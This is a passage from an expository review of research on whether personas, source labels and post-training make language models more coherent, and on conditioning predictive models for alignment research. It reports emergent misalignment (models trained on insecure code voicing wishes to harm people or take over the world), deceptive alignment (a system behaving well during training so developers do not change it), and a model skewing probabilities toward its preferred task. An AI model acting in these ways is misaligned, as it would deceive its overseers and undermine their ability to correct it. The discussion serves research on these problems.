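*Revealed Rationality* (Wen, 2025) comes close to testing whether an expert author improves coherence. It reports that giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made their choices under a budget substantially less consistent, as measured by the kind of test Afriat's theorem provides. If the roles had led the models to imitate more careful authors, the choices should have become more consistent.

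One explanation is that the models had little room to improve. A model that starts at 0.997 can gain at most 0.003 but can lose much more. The role also gives little information about the tastes that the test measures, so, as with Ida, Jon and Kim, there is no reason to expect it to remove circular preferences. That would explain why a role has no effect, but some other cause, such as a distracting prompt, would be needed to explain why it makes a model less consistent.

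In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar loss with ordinary personas. They collected 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, asked models whether they agreed with each one, and wrote two reversed versions of each. For example, "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead" became "Poor people do not lack a competitive drive to get ahead" and "Poor people have a competitive drive to get ahead". A consistent model should give opposite answers to a statement and its reversal.

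The models answered with greedy selection, so random sampling cannot explain their contradictions. On these reversals, 10 of 15 models scored near 0.5 or lower. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and agreeing with everything would score 0. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers replaced a line break with a space.

Shu and colleagues then repeated the test with 10 models, putting a persona at the start of the prompt. Every persona lowered the average consistency, even "You are a normal person." One was a conscientious person described as "well-organized, reliable, disciplined and meticulous", which is close to a description of a careful author.

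Describing a person in more detail did not fix the inconsistency. A prompt that listed 35 traits produced some of the least consistent answers, but it described the same person as both "pacifistic" and "pro-military", so perhaps the model should not have been consistent about that person. Personas did improve consistency on some of the questions they were about. For instance, models told to be an extrovert became more consistent about extroversion but less consistent about other subjects. This is roughly what one would expect if a persona narrows down the author's opinions only on the subjects it mentions, though that would not explain why consistency fell on other subjects.

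The study did not test an expert, and it assumed without checking that people would answer the reversed statements consistently. People too sometimes agree with both a statement and its opposite, especially when a questionnaire is long.

### Personas under interrogation

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned 63 human volunteers and eight groups of ten simulated people. Five groups used Gemini 3 Flash with written profiles, two used models with extra training for playing personas, and one came from the chatbot service Character.ai. Each session began with ten questions about matters such as age and family. A program then asked 40 more that built on earlier answers, while searching the web to check claims about real places and institutions. Finally, it repeated the opening questions.

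Chained questions can expose contradictions that don't appear in any two answers alone. One persona named a spouse, later said that person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year on the marriage certificate. The last two answers contradict each other only because both are about the spouse named in the first.

No group matched the volunteers on a score that combined freedom from contradiction, agreement with outside facts and stability when questions were repeated. But the parts of that score give a different picture:

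| Group | Answers without contradiction | Substantive answers | Same answers in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 94% | 86% | not tested |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 92% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 79% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 84% |
| Descriptive Persona | 97% | 60% | 82% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% | 31% |
| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 87% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 55% |
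| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 59% |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the volunteers did. They scored worse overall mainly because they gave evasive or irrelevant answers, or made few claims that the program could check. Kim and colleagues count evasion against a persona because someone who never says anything definite cannot be caught in a contradiction. That is reasonable if the persona has to stand in for a person in a survey. But if the question is whether a simulated author is coherent, the headline result overstates the personas' failure.

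A low rate of contradictions can also be misleading. Consistent LLM contradicted itself in only 4% of its answers but gave a substantive answer to only one question in five. Researchers who test expert authors have to watch for this too, because an expert persona that adds caveats and avoids committing itself may look more coherent than one that answers the question.

The last column fits the earlier point that contradictions are more likely between documents than within one, because in a new session the model has to make up again any details the profile doesn't specify. Greedy selection did not reliably help when the researchers also shuffled the questions. Consistent LLM fell from 31% to 15%, while DeepPersona rose from 92% to 95%. A written profile can therefore hold many facts about an author fixed, but a model's answers may still depend on the order of the questions.

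A persona's stated preferences may also not match its choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 profiles that differed in how much the persona cared about its own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then took 15 standard tests of these preferences and played three games in which these aims conflict, including one about sharing a limited resource.

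Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict the models' behavior in the games, but estimates from one game had some success in predicting behavior in the others. Abels and colleagues allow for the possibility that a player has steady preferences but acts on them badly, for example by looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move. A persona that claims to care about the environment and then uses up a shared resource could have contradictory preferences or be planning poorly. Telling it to be a more careful person might improve its planning without changing its preferences.

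### Whether personas share a preference representation

If the network ranked options in a different way for every persona, coherence under one persona would be little evidence of coherence under another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, examined this in the post-trained models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which it chose to do, and assigned the tasks scores that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the network's internal activations. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

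They applied the assistant's probe to Gemma while it played other personas. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with an "evil" persona's scores, even though those scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that only predicted what the assistant likes should have done no better than −0.15. The probe also rated harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model played the assistant, and above them when it played the evil persona. In tests of seven personas, a probe trained on any one of them predicted each of the others' preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain.

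The probe's direction also affected choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, this could move the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to represent different personas' preferences, while the persona determines what those preferences are.

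The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The probe did not transfer at all between Qwen's default assistant and a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained to be a sadist. They also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas. So the study gives little support to the idea that a persona prompt merely disguises one underlying agent whose coherence stays the same whatever the prompt.

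None of this measures how coherent any persona is. The fitting procedure gives each task a single score even if the choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Two personas can also share a representation even if one is much less consistent. But the same kind of data could show whether some personas have more consistent preferences than others, by counting the cycles in each persona's choices.

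### Incoherence as variance

A different use of the word appears in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It asks whether AI systems fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. The researchers ran reasoning models many times on the same tasks and divided their error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

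Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Qwen3, and the tasks included science questions, programming and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models' errors tended to be less incoherent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

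One objection is that this is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that always gives rain a probability of 0.5 and no rain 0.6 has no variance, so its incoherence is 0, yet anyone can make a Dutch book against it. GPT-OSS-120B came close to this in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. Conversely, a model that samples a different careful forecaster each time may have high variance even if each forecaster is self-consistent.

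Another difficulty is that incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. An old model answers 60 or 80 equally often, so its squared bias is 900, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 10%. A new model answers 95 or 105 equally often, so it has no bias and a variance of only 25, but its incoherence is 100%. The new model's answers are closer together and closer to the truth, yet its incoherence is ten times as high. Hägele and colleagues say they want to know what errors look like, not how often they occur, and the measure suits that purpose.

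This helps explain why reasoning seems to improve coherence in some studies and harm it in others. In the gambles, reasoning brought GPT-4o closer to a coherent rule, and Tak and colleagues found that more reasoning led to fewer violations of the axioms. Both results are compatible with variance making up a larger share of the remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more coherent, but that its errors were much more incoherent when it happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem. In those unusually long attempts, the model may have reasoned for longer because it had already gone wrong.

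Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 300, the incoherence is 75%. Averaging 30 independent answers cuts the variance to 10 and leaves the bias unchanged, so the incoherence falls to 9%. Averaging coherent forecasts also keeps them coherent. Preferences, though, can become less coherent, because taking the majority of many samples has nearly the same effect as greedy selection, which produced a circle from Ida, Jon and Kim every time.

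In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on imitation, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to predict the steps of a mathematical procedure that always moves downhill toward the lowest point of a curved surface. All the training data came from this one consistent source. Larger models made smaller errors, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Even if a prompt gave all the weight to an ideal author, a network might still reproduce that author inconsistently. The task was far simpler than writing, though, and the experiment doesn't show how large this problem would be in a language model.

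### The missing experiment

None of these studies set out to vary the author of a base model's text and score the coherence of the result. Shu and colleagues may have come close unintentionally, because their larger set of models included the base versions of Llama 2. But they don't name the ten models that received personas, and none of the personas was an expert. Wen tested experts, but compared roles that give little information about a person's tastes. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasters, but had no condition without that role.

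The experiment would not be difficult. It needs a base model, a few hundred groups of related questions and a set of documents that differ only in who appears to have written them. A question such as the chance that a parliament passes a bill could form the last line of a forecasting newsletter, with the model supplying the number. Each question should come in its own document, since questions that share a context can be consistent for that reason alone. With 200 groups of three questions and six kinds of author, the model would have to complete 3,600 short documents. The authors could be as follows:

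| Apparent author | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how coherent the model is without conditioning |
| A named forecaster with a good record | Tests an expert author |
| A named crank with fixed opinions | Separates having one author from having a careful one |
| A named person with irrelevant details | Shows the effect of simply adding text |
| A flawless forecaster who never existed | Tests an idealized author |
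| A careless amateur | Checks that the model responds to authors at all |

The crank is the most important control. If naming the crank as the author improves coherence as much as naming the forecaster, the benefit comes from settling on one writer, and expertise adds nothing to coherence. The crank's answers would then be coherent but probably wrong. If only the forecaster helps, the model has learned something about careful reasoning. If the person with irrelevant details helps as much as the forecaster, the improvement has little to do with the author's character.

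The scoring should cover both the model's internal probabilities and the answers it prints, since in Goldstein's examples only the printed answers are incoherent. The same documents could include choices between pairs of options to test for circular preferences. The scoring would also need to count unusable answers, so that an author who avoids the question doesn't score best, and to record accuracy once the events have happened.

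Running the same documents through a post-trained version of the model would then show how much of the effect post-training removes. If the label helps the base model but not the assistant, expert prompts may have given disappointing results because the assistant already writes as a competent author. If the label helps neither model, that explanation fails, at least for coherence.

The test should describe the flawless forecaster in more than one way, because a claim of perfect rationality suggests fiction or advertising. Another description could give a plain name, an institution and a history of published forecasts. Comparing the results would show whether a poor result comes from the model's inability to extrapolate beyond real authors or from the wrong kind of document. The answers would count as extrapolation only if they were more coherent than those of the best real forecaster in the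 test, under both sampling and greedy selection, because greedy selection alone can remove random slips.

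## Training on labelled sources and selected characters

A prompt can only draw on associations the model has already learned, and writers seldom describe themselves reliably. Developers can address this by labelling the training text with its source or quality. The model then learns what kind of text follows each label, and a user can later include the same label in a prompt.

Suppose again that experts wrote 2% of the texts. A program labels 90% of the experts' texts "expert", along with 1% of everyone else's. The label raises the odds that an expert wrote a text from 1:49 to 90:49, a probability of 65%, compared with 29% for the self-description in the earlier example. Writers also can't attach the label themselves. But more than a third of the labelled texts still come from non-experts, because non-experts wrote 98% of all the texts. To reach 95%, the program could mislabel only about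 one in a thousand non-expert texts.

### Labels for quality

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested such labels on small models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce less offensive text, less personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that follows the language's style guide. A program scored every sentence or line of code in the training data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one according to its score. To generate text, they prompted the model with a "good" marker.

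The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them for offensiveness, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.0141 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.0011 for the one trained with markers. The same program assigned the markers and scored the samples, so the scores would miss any offensive text it couldn't recognise. Deleting the bad text also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it made the model's predictions noticeably less like GPT-3's, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. Training with markers let the model learn from the bad text without imitating it.

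It also helped to use the markers from the start. For personal information, the model that had them throughout training scored 0.0013. Models that had them only for the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. (The paper gives the last amount as 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the whole training set, so it presumably means 330 million.)

A prompt could still partly override the markers. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts designed to provoke bad text, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. The models trained with markers resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did, but their scores kept getting worse through the tenth round.

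The results for code were less encouraging. Style markers made the code tidier, but the model did worse than an ordinary one on problems that test whether a program works. Similarly, the expert prompts made a chatbot's answers sound more professional without making them more accurate. A label brings out the quality it was based on, but may not improve others.

Coherence is difficult to label in this way. A program can judge whether a sentence is rude from that sentence alone, but a contradiction usually involves at least two statements. To target coherence, developers would have to compare an author's statements with each other and label the author or the whole document.

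### Labels for source

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled documents with the address of the website they came from, which is already available for most web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the address before each document but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo.

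Gao and colleagues' main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Across ten tests of knowledge and common sense, it averaged 56.7% without an address in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. However, scores fell on three of the ten tests. They trained each model only once because of the cost, though they expect little variation between runs.

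They then put the address of a real site before test questions, without any sample questions. These are the percentages of correct answers on four of the tests, three of which are about science:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
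| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On average, the trivia site's address raised the score by 3.5 points and the forum's lowered it by 1.7. With chatbots, cues of incompetence usually had the larger effect. This reversal is consistent with the different starting weights of base models and chatbots, but two addresses are not much evidence. The trivia site's address may also have helped just by indicating that the text was a quiz.

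Invented addresses helped less. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as a site called "factquizmaster", and did not try out alternatives. With five sample questions in the prompt, these addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The gain for MeCo amounts to about 50 more correct answers in 10,000. (The paper's introduction credits the invented quiz site with a gain of six points on common-sense questions, but its detailed results show a gain of that size only for the real trivia site.)

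So a model can respond to a source that never existed, presumably because parts of the source's name, such as "fact" and "quiz", occur in the names of real sites. This is the closest these experiments come to an idealized author, though the resemblance is weak. Nothing suggests that the model answered better than the best real quiz sites would have.

The gain in training did not require the names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, apparently because the strings still showed which documents came from the same site. But nobody could invent a useful new address for such a model, because it would not have learned to associate a new random string with anything.

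Labels can also hurt performance. A model that saw addresses throughout training, with no unlabelled documents at the end, averaged only 50.3% when the prompt had no address. It had never had to infer a text's source from the text alone. Researchers have only begun to study when source labels help. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found benefits when the sources have certain similarities. Gao and colleagues say they don't know how their own method works, and they did not test how it interacts with post-training.

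How much a site's address can help coherence depends largely on how many people write for the site. A large forum has thousands of writers with different opinions, so its address does little to narrow the text down to one person's opinions, while a personal blog usually has one author. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, the 2% of sites with the most documents supplied 65% of the text, and MeCo did better when the smaller sites kept their addresses too. Some of those smaller sites probably have a single author, so their addresses could work like the author labels missing from Andreas's encyclopedia.

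### Post-training as the selection of a character

Developers can also train a condition into a model without labels. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can simulate. They treat each training example as evidence about this character. Training a model to answer a message with a certain reply makes it put more weight on characters who would give that reply. A prompt similarly shifts weight toward authors who fit it, but the change from training stays in the network after the conversation ends. They think the strictest version of this view, in which training only shifts these weights, is probably too strong.

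Some of their evidence comes from training that describes a character without showing its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model did so in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. The model already knew German, but describing an ideal reasoner in the same way, with statements that the Assistant never contradicts itself, can't supply the calculations needed to keep hundreds of probabilities consistent.

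In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told models to play various characters and recorded the models' internal activations for each one. The main direction along which these activations differed closely matched the difference between the default Assistant and the other characters. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to have used a range of characters that the base models already represented.

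But the Assistant is not a very consistent character. Claude has written about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook. Marks and colleagues see these claims as evidence for their view, because a model that builds its Assistant out of human characters will sometimes make it talk as if it were human. The same assistants readily say that they are AI systems, so these claims are also contradictions of the kind that training in a character is supposed to prevent.

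The character may be poorly defined. *the void 1*, a discussion of a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, advises developers not to teach the assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because this definition is circular. If the assistant is whatever the model predicts, and the model predicts whatever the assistant would say, neither determines what the assistant says. A novelist who knows only that a character is "the person in this novel" has the same problem.

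### Narrow training that changes the whole character

If training shifts weight between whole characters, a few narrow examples should affect unrelated behaviour too. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to write code with security holes in response to ordinary requests, and its output began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

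Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what kind of person would write such text. The made-up numbers below illustrate the explanation. Each column gives the weight on three kinds of programmer after a given number of insecure answers. A competent programmer would write an insecure answer 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 50%.

| Programmer | Before training | After one example | After five examples |
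|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98% | 70% | less than 0.01% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 27% | 16% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 4% | 84% |

The explanation also accounts for why models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the user's messages asked for insecure code. A helpful programmer will write it on request as readily as a malicious one, so the examples are not evidence of the programmer's character.

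Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that one feature of GPT-4o's activations, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was more active after such training. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or suppressing this feature. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

In the discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that its theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, the reader argued, so a model that stayed harmless would also have counted as evidence for the theory. An author replied that the training examples were not typical careless code, estimating that about a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file for no apparent reason. The author added that the theory only requires malicious behaviour to become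 more common.

The reader's objection seems partly right. In the table, the careless programmer is much more likely than the malicious one after one example but much less likely after five, so the prediction depends on numbers nobody has measured. The real models also rarely behave maliciously, whereas the simple calculation soon makes malice the most likely explanation. The bird names are better evidence, and the reader agreed they are harder to explain away. Successful predictions made before an experiment would be even more convincing.

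Emergent misalignment shows that training can change a model's character across many subjects at once, whereas the personas in Shu and colleagues' prompts improved consistency at most on the subjects they described. In principle, training a model on careful answers in one field could make it more careful in others. But the emergently misaligned models were not more coherent. If a model gives a malicious answer 5% of the time and a benign one otherwise, two answers to the same question will conflict almost 10% of the time, when before the training they might never have conflicted.

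### Objections to the simulator picture

Some critics doubt that simulating an author explains much of what a network does. Someone playing a role still does a lot of thinking as themselves, and current models know more than any human author, so no real writer could have produced everything these models write. Saying that a model predicts what the likely author would write may only restate its training task, just as "it chooses moves that win" describes a chess program's purpose but not how it plays.

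Chess offers some support for this. Maia-2 represented threats accurately even when it predicted weak players who overlooked them. Much of its computation therefore did not depend on the player. If there is an error in this kind of shared computation, naming a more careful author will not correct it. Defenders can reply that the picture describes only a base model's output, not its internal workings. It can then still be used to predict which prompts will help, but not to show that a better author will always improve the reasoning.

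Another objection is that a language model might acquire dispositions that no author ever had if it goes through enough reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results rather than training it to match text. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning without seeing any human games, so their skill did not come from simulating anyone. One reader of the essay suggested that ChatGPT-4o had learned to keep users engaged in ways that probably never occurred in its pretraining text.

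Another reader cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI development. In it, developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, but later training for difficult tasks gradually distorts this character. "Honest", for instance, comes to allow convenient exceptions. The reader thought the distinction between the Assistant and the underlying model would break down as this training continued. Marks and colleagues accept that their theory could become less useful as post-training grows, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. They also cite mixed evidence on whether post-training creates new abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pretraining data, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

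This objection doesn't imply that such models will be incoherent. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding good forecasts also made them more consistent, whether or not any forecaster in the training text had been that consistent. If the objection is correct, reinforcement learning could exceed the ceiling on coherence because it doesn't depend on imitation.

A system can also be incoherent when every character it simulates is coherent. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. They want a single author, but the model could learn to simulate two, answering as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, but the system would tell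 users who won an election in late 2024 and deny having heard of the Olympics held that summer.

### Trained conditions and prompted ones

*Persistent Personas?* (2026) reports that models followed their prompted personas less and less over long conversations, especially when they also had a task to complete, and that their answers became more like those of a model without a persona. Conditioning through training does not depend on an instruction given much earlier in the conversation.

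*The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues note that emotional conversations, among others, can move a model away from it. Keeping a model's activations within a fixed range along the axis made its behaviour more stable, even against prompts designed to bring out a different character. This goes further than a label or a prompt because it directly limits the network's activations as it runs. But it keeps the model close to the Assistant, so any gain in coherence depends on how coherent the Assistant is.

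In one experiment, post-training clearly made a model's predictions less coherent. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant the task Claude prefers, a probability problem, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's text, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the text, it consistently gave the side that led to its preferred task a higher probability, while the base model usually stayed near 50%.

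Suppose two such texts describe the same flip, with the tasks swapped in the second. If the model gives 1% to tails in the first and 1% to heads in the second, someone can buy a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome for a total of 2 cents, and is certain to make 98 cents. These probabilities are predictions about how a text will continue, and the model might do better if someone asked it directly for the odds. But they show that training in a character can distort probabilities that the base model had roughly right.

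None of the studies of labels measured coherence, so the case for using labels to improve it is indirect. The invented addresses had a larger effect on the model trained with addresses than on the ordinary one, and the quality markers reduced offensive text by a factor of about 13. A direct test could train a model on single-author blogs, each labelled with a random string. If adding a blog's string to the prompt made the model's forecasts and preferences more coherent, the improvement would have to come from settling on one writer, since a random string contains no information about expertise. Researchers could then repeat the training with labels that also rate how consistent each author is. If they reserved the highest rating for the test, they could see whether the model can simulate an author more consistent than any in its training data.

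## The proposal to condition predictors instead of training agents

Developers who want an AI system to do research can train it as an agent, rewarding it when it gets results. If the rewards are slightly wrong, the agent may pursue something nobody intended. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers instead keep the model as a predictor and have it predict what trustworthy people would write if they had done the research in favourable circumstances. Under this approach, the choice of simulated author affects safety as well as the quality of the research.

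Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could simulate only an author. What people write depends on what happens around them, so a model that predicts a reporter's article about a flood has to predict something about the flood. A user can therefore also condition on the writer's circumstances, such as how many years a research team had to finish its work.

### Conditions on what the data could record

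Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the process by which events lead to web pages and those pages end up in the training data. They take the comparison from an earlier report by Christiano and others, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and block the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. A program that predicts only the footage would make the same prediction whether or not the diamond was there.

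A user can therefore ask what follows if the camera shows a diamond, but not what follows if the vault contains one. A condition on what the camera shows is an observation conditional. For an observation $o$ and a possible state of the world $w$, an ideal predictor uses

$$P(w \mid o) \propto P(w)\, P(o \mid w)$$

which is the earlier formula for authors with worlds in their place. Suppose a real cure for some disease appears in one year out of 1,000, and newspapers always report it. In one year out of 100, they report a cure that doesn't work. Given a newspaper report of a cure, the odds that it works are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A prompt that contains such a report mostly leads to worlds with a false alarm.

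A model's inference from an observation also depends on what other information it has. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt shows Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one trained on data showing that he grew up there may infer an earthquake instead. The same prompt can therefore lead models to infer quite different situations, and the user may not notice.

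### A request for alignment research

The paper's main example is AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The user first decides whose work to ask for, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend human researchers. The user then chooses circumstances in which these people would do well and describes them through things that could appear in the training data. The prompt might be the top of a page from the Alignment Forum, a website where such researchers publish, dated several years in the future. To predict the rest of the page, the model would have to work out what the researchers had discovered by then. People would then check the result and use whatever holds up.

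A more modest version is to condition the model on one existing researcher having a good day after a good night's sleep. Hubinger and colleagues point out that researchers' best and worst days differ a lot, so a long run of best days could be very useful. The model barely has to go beyond its data, because it is predicting an expert author in slightly better circumstances than usual.

The page from several years ahead calls for an idealized author, since its writers would know more than anyone in the training data. The prompt gives them more time and better colleagues and leaves the model to infer that they know more, because calling them perfect would suggest fiction or advertising. For Hubinger and colleagues, the advantage over training a model to imitate particular people is that a predictor might produce work that nobody in its data could have done. However, a network that can't do several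 years' worth of research can at best predict how the page would sound.

Written step-by-step reasoning could help with this, since it splits up a hard prediction and suggests that a good reasoner is writing. But on this view, each step is a prediction of what some reasoner would write next, so the steps will contain mistakes if that reasoner is careless and will be misleading if the reasoner wants to mislead. Careful-looking steps are also only an observation, and they don't show that the reasoner is trustworthy, since a skilled fraud could have written them. The user therefore has to pick a trustworthy reasoner before relying on the reasoning.

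### The GPT-3.5 demonstration

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of the request with greedy selection on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model first wrote that there is no single solution, then gave general advice about defining goals. They then added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, where ARC stands for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The model instead wrote that the report presented a full solution, and it described what the report would cover.

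The change fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about the author, because a research centre is more likely than an essayist to publish a solution under that title. But the passage Hubinger and colleagues print is an introduction to a solution and doesn't include the solution itself. As they say, it shows that the model predicted a document claiming to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that this was the model's best attempt. Comparing two headings also can't show whether the centre's name mattered or just the words "Technical Report", which lead readers to expect more detail than an essay title does.

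They report using the first output for each prompt, but they had dropped an earlier example that relied on a future date because further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect. The research centre's name did not seem to work on davinci, the base model, so the demonstration comes from a post-trained model, although the proposal is about predictors.

### Why prediction might be a safer goal to train

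Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training is more likely to produce an honest predictor than an agent with the intended goal. They reason that the predictor's goal takes less information to specify to a system that already has a good model of the world. "Output the likely next token" takes very little, because nearly all the difficulty is in modelling the world. "Satisfy human preferences" takes more, because the specification must also define what counts as a preference and whose preferences count.

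If the intended goal is complicated, training may produce a system with a simpler one. Such a system could still behave well during training, because good behaviour keeps developers from changing it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Prediction is already a simple goal, so training is less likely to replace it with a simpler one. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, as janus had already argued.

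Hubinger and colleagues discuss some gaps in this argument. A predictor also needs a rule for which "camera" it is predicting, for instance whether to include pages that nobody has published yet, and that rule may be complicated. A deceptive system could do without such a rule, since it could work out at each moment what its developers expected. People also make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people well must represent such plans, and later training could turn that ability into plans of the model's own. The argument is a reason for hope, but it can't be used to estimate the risk because nobody has measured how complicated these goals are inside a network.

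### Fiction and future dates

Even a perfect predictor can fail to produce the text a user wants. The title *The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)* could belong to a real breakthrough or to an April Fools' joke. If a real breakthrough is very unlikely, the model will predict a joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that would seldom accompany a joke, such as technical reviews on other sites, news reports and cryptographically signed endorsements.

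Enough independent observations of this kind would outweigh the jokes, just as several independent cues can pick out an expert. But each addition also makes the whole scenario less likely, which leaves more room for stranger explanations. (One of these is that a dangerous AI system wrote the textbook.)

A future date raises a similar problem. The training data contain no pages from 2050, but they contain stories set in 2050, so a page with that date looks like present-day fiction. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 models tended to use "today" for the actual present even when asked to write from the future. When they asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100, and it accepted news of snow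 in New York in July. They concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

One proposed remedy is to train on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. Most of these predictions would span short periods, though, and skill at predicting next week may not carry over to predicting the next decade. Another remedy is to label every training document with its date and web address, then prompt with a trusted address and a future date. Gao and colleagues found that web addresses can influence a model's answers. Dhingra and others had already added dates to a language model's training in 2022, a change that *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) calls simple but effective. If the labels appear at random points in the text, a user can also have the model fill one in to find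 out which source and date it is predicting.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that training labels must be accurate. Even a few mistakes could spoil the method, because a correct label never carries a future date. If three documents in a billion are misdated 2050, every training example with that date is present-day text, and a good predictor will learn that "2050" means a wrong label.

### What year a model writes from

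Later research suggests that telling a model the date changes only part of its behaviour. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as current in two ways. They asked models what year it was, and they had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If "was" is more likely to come next than "is" or "will", the model is treating 1960 as past. In 13 base models, the year in which present and future forms became more likely than past forms was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

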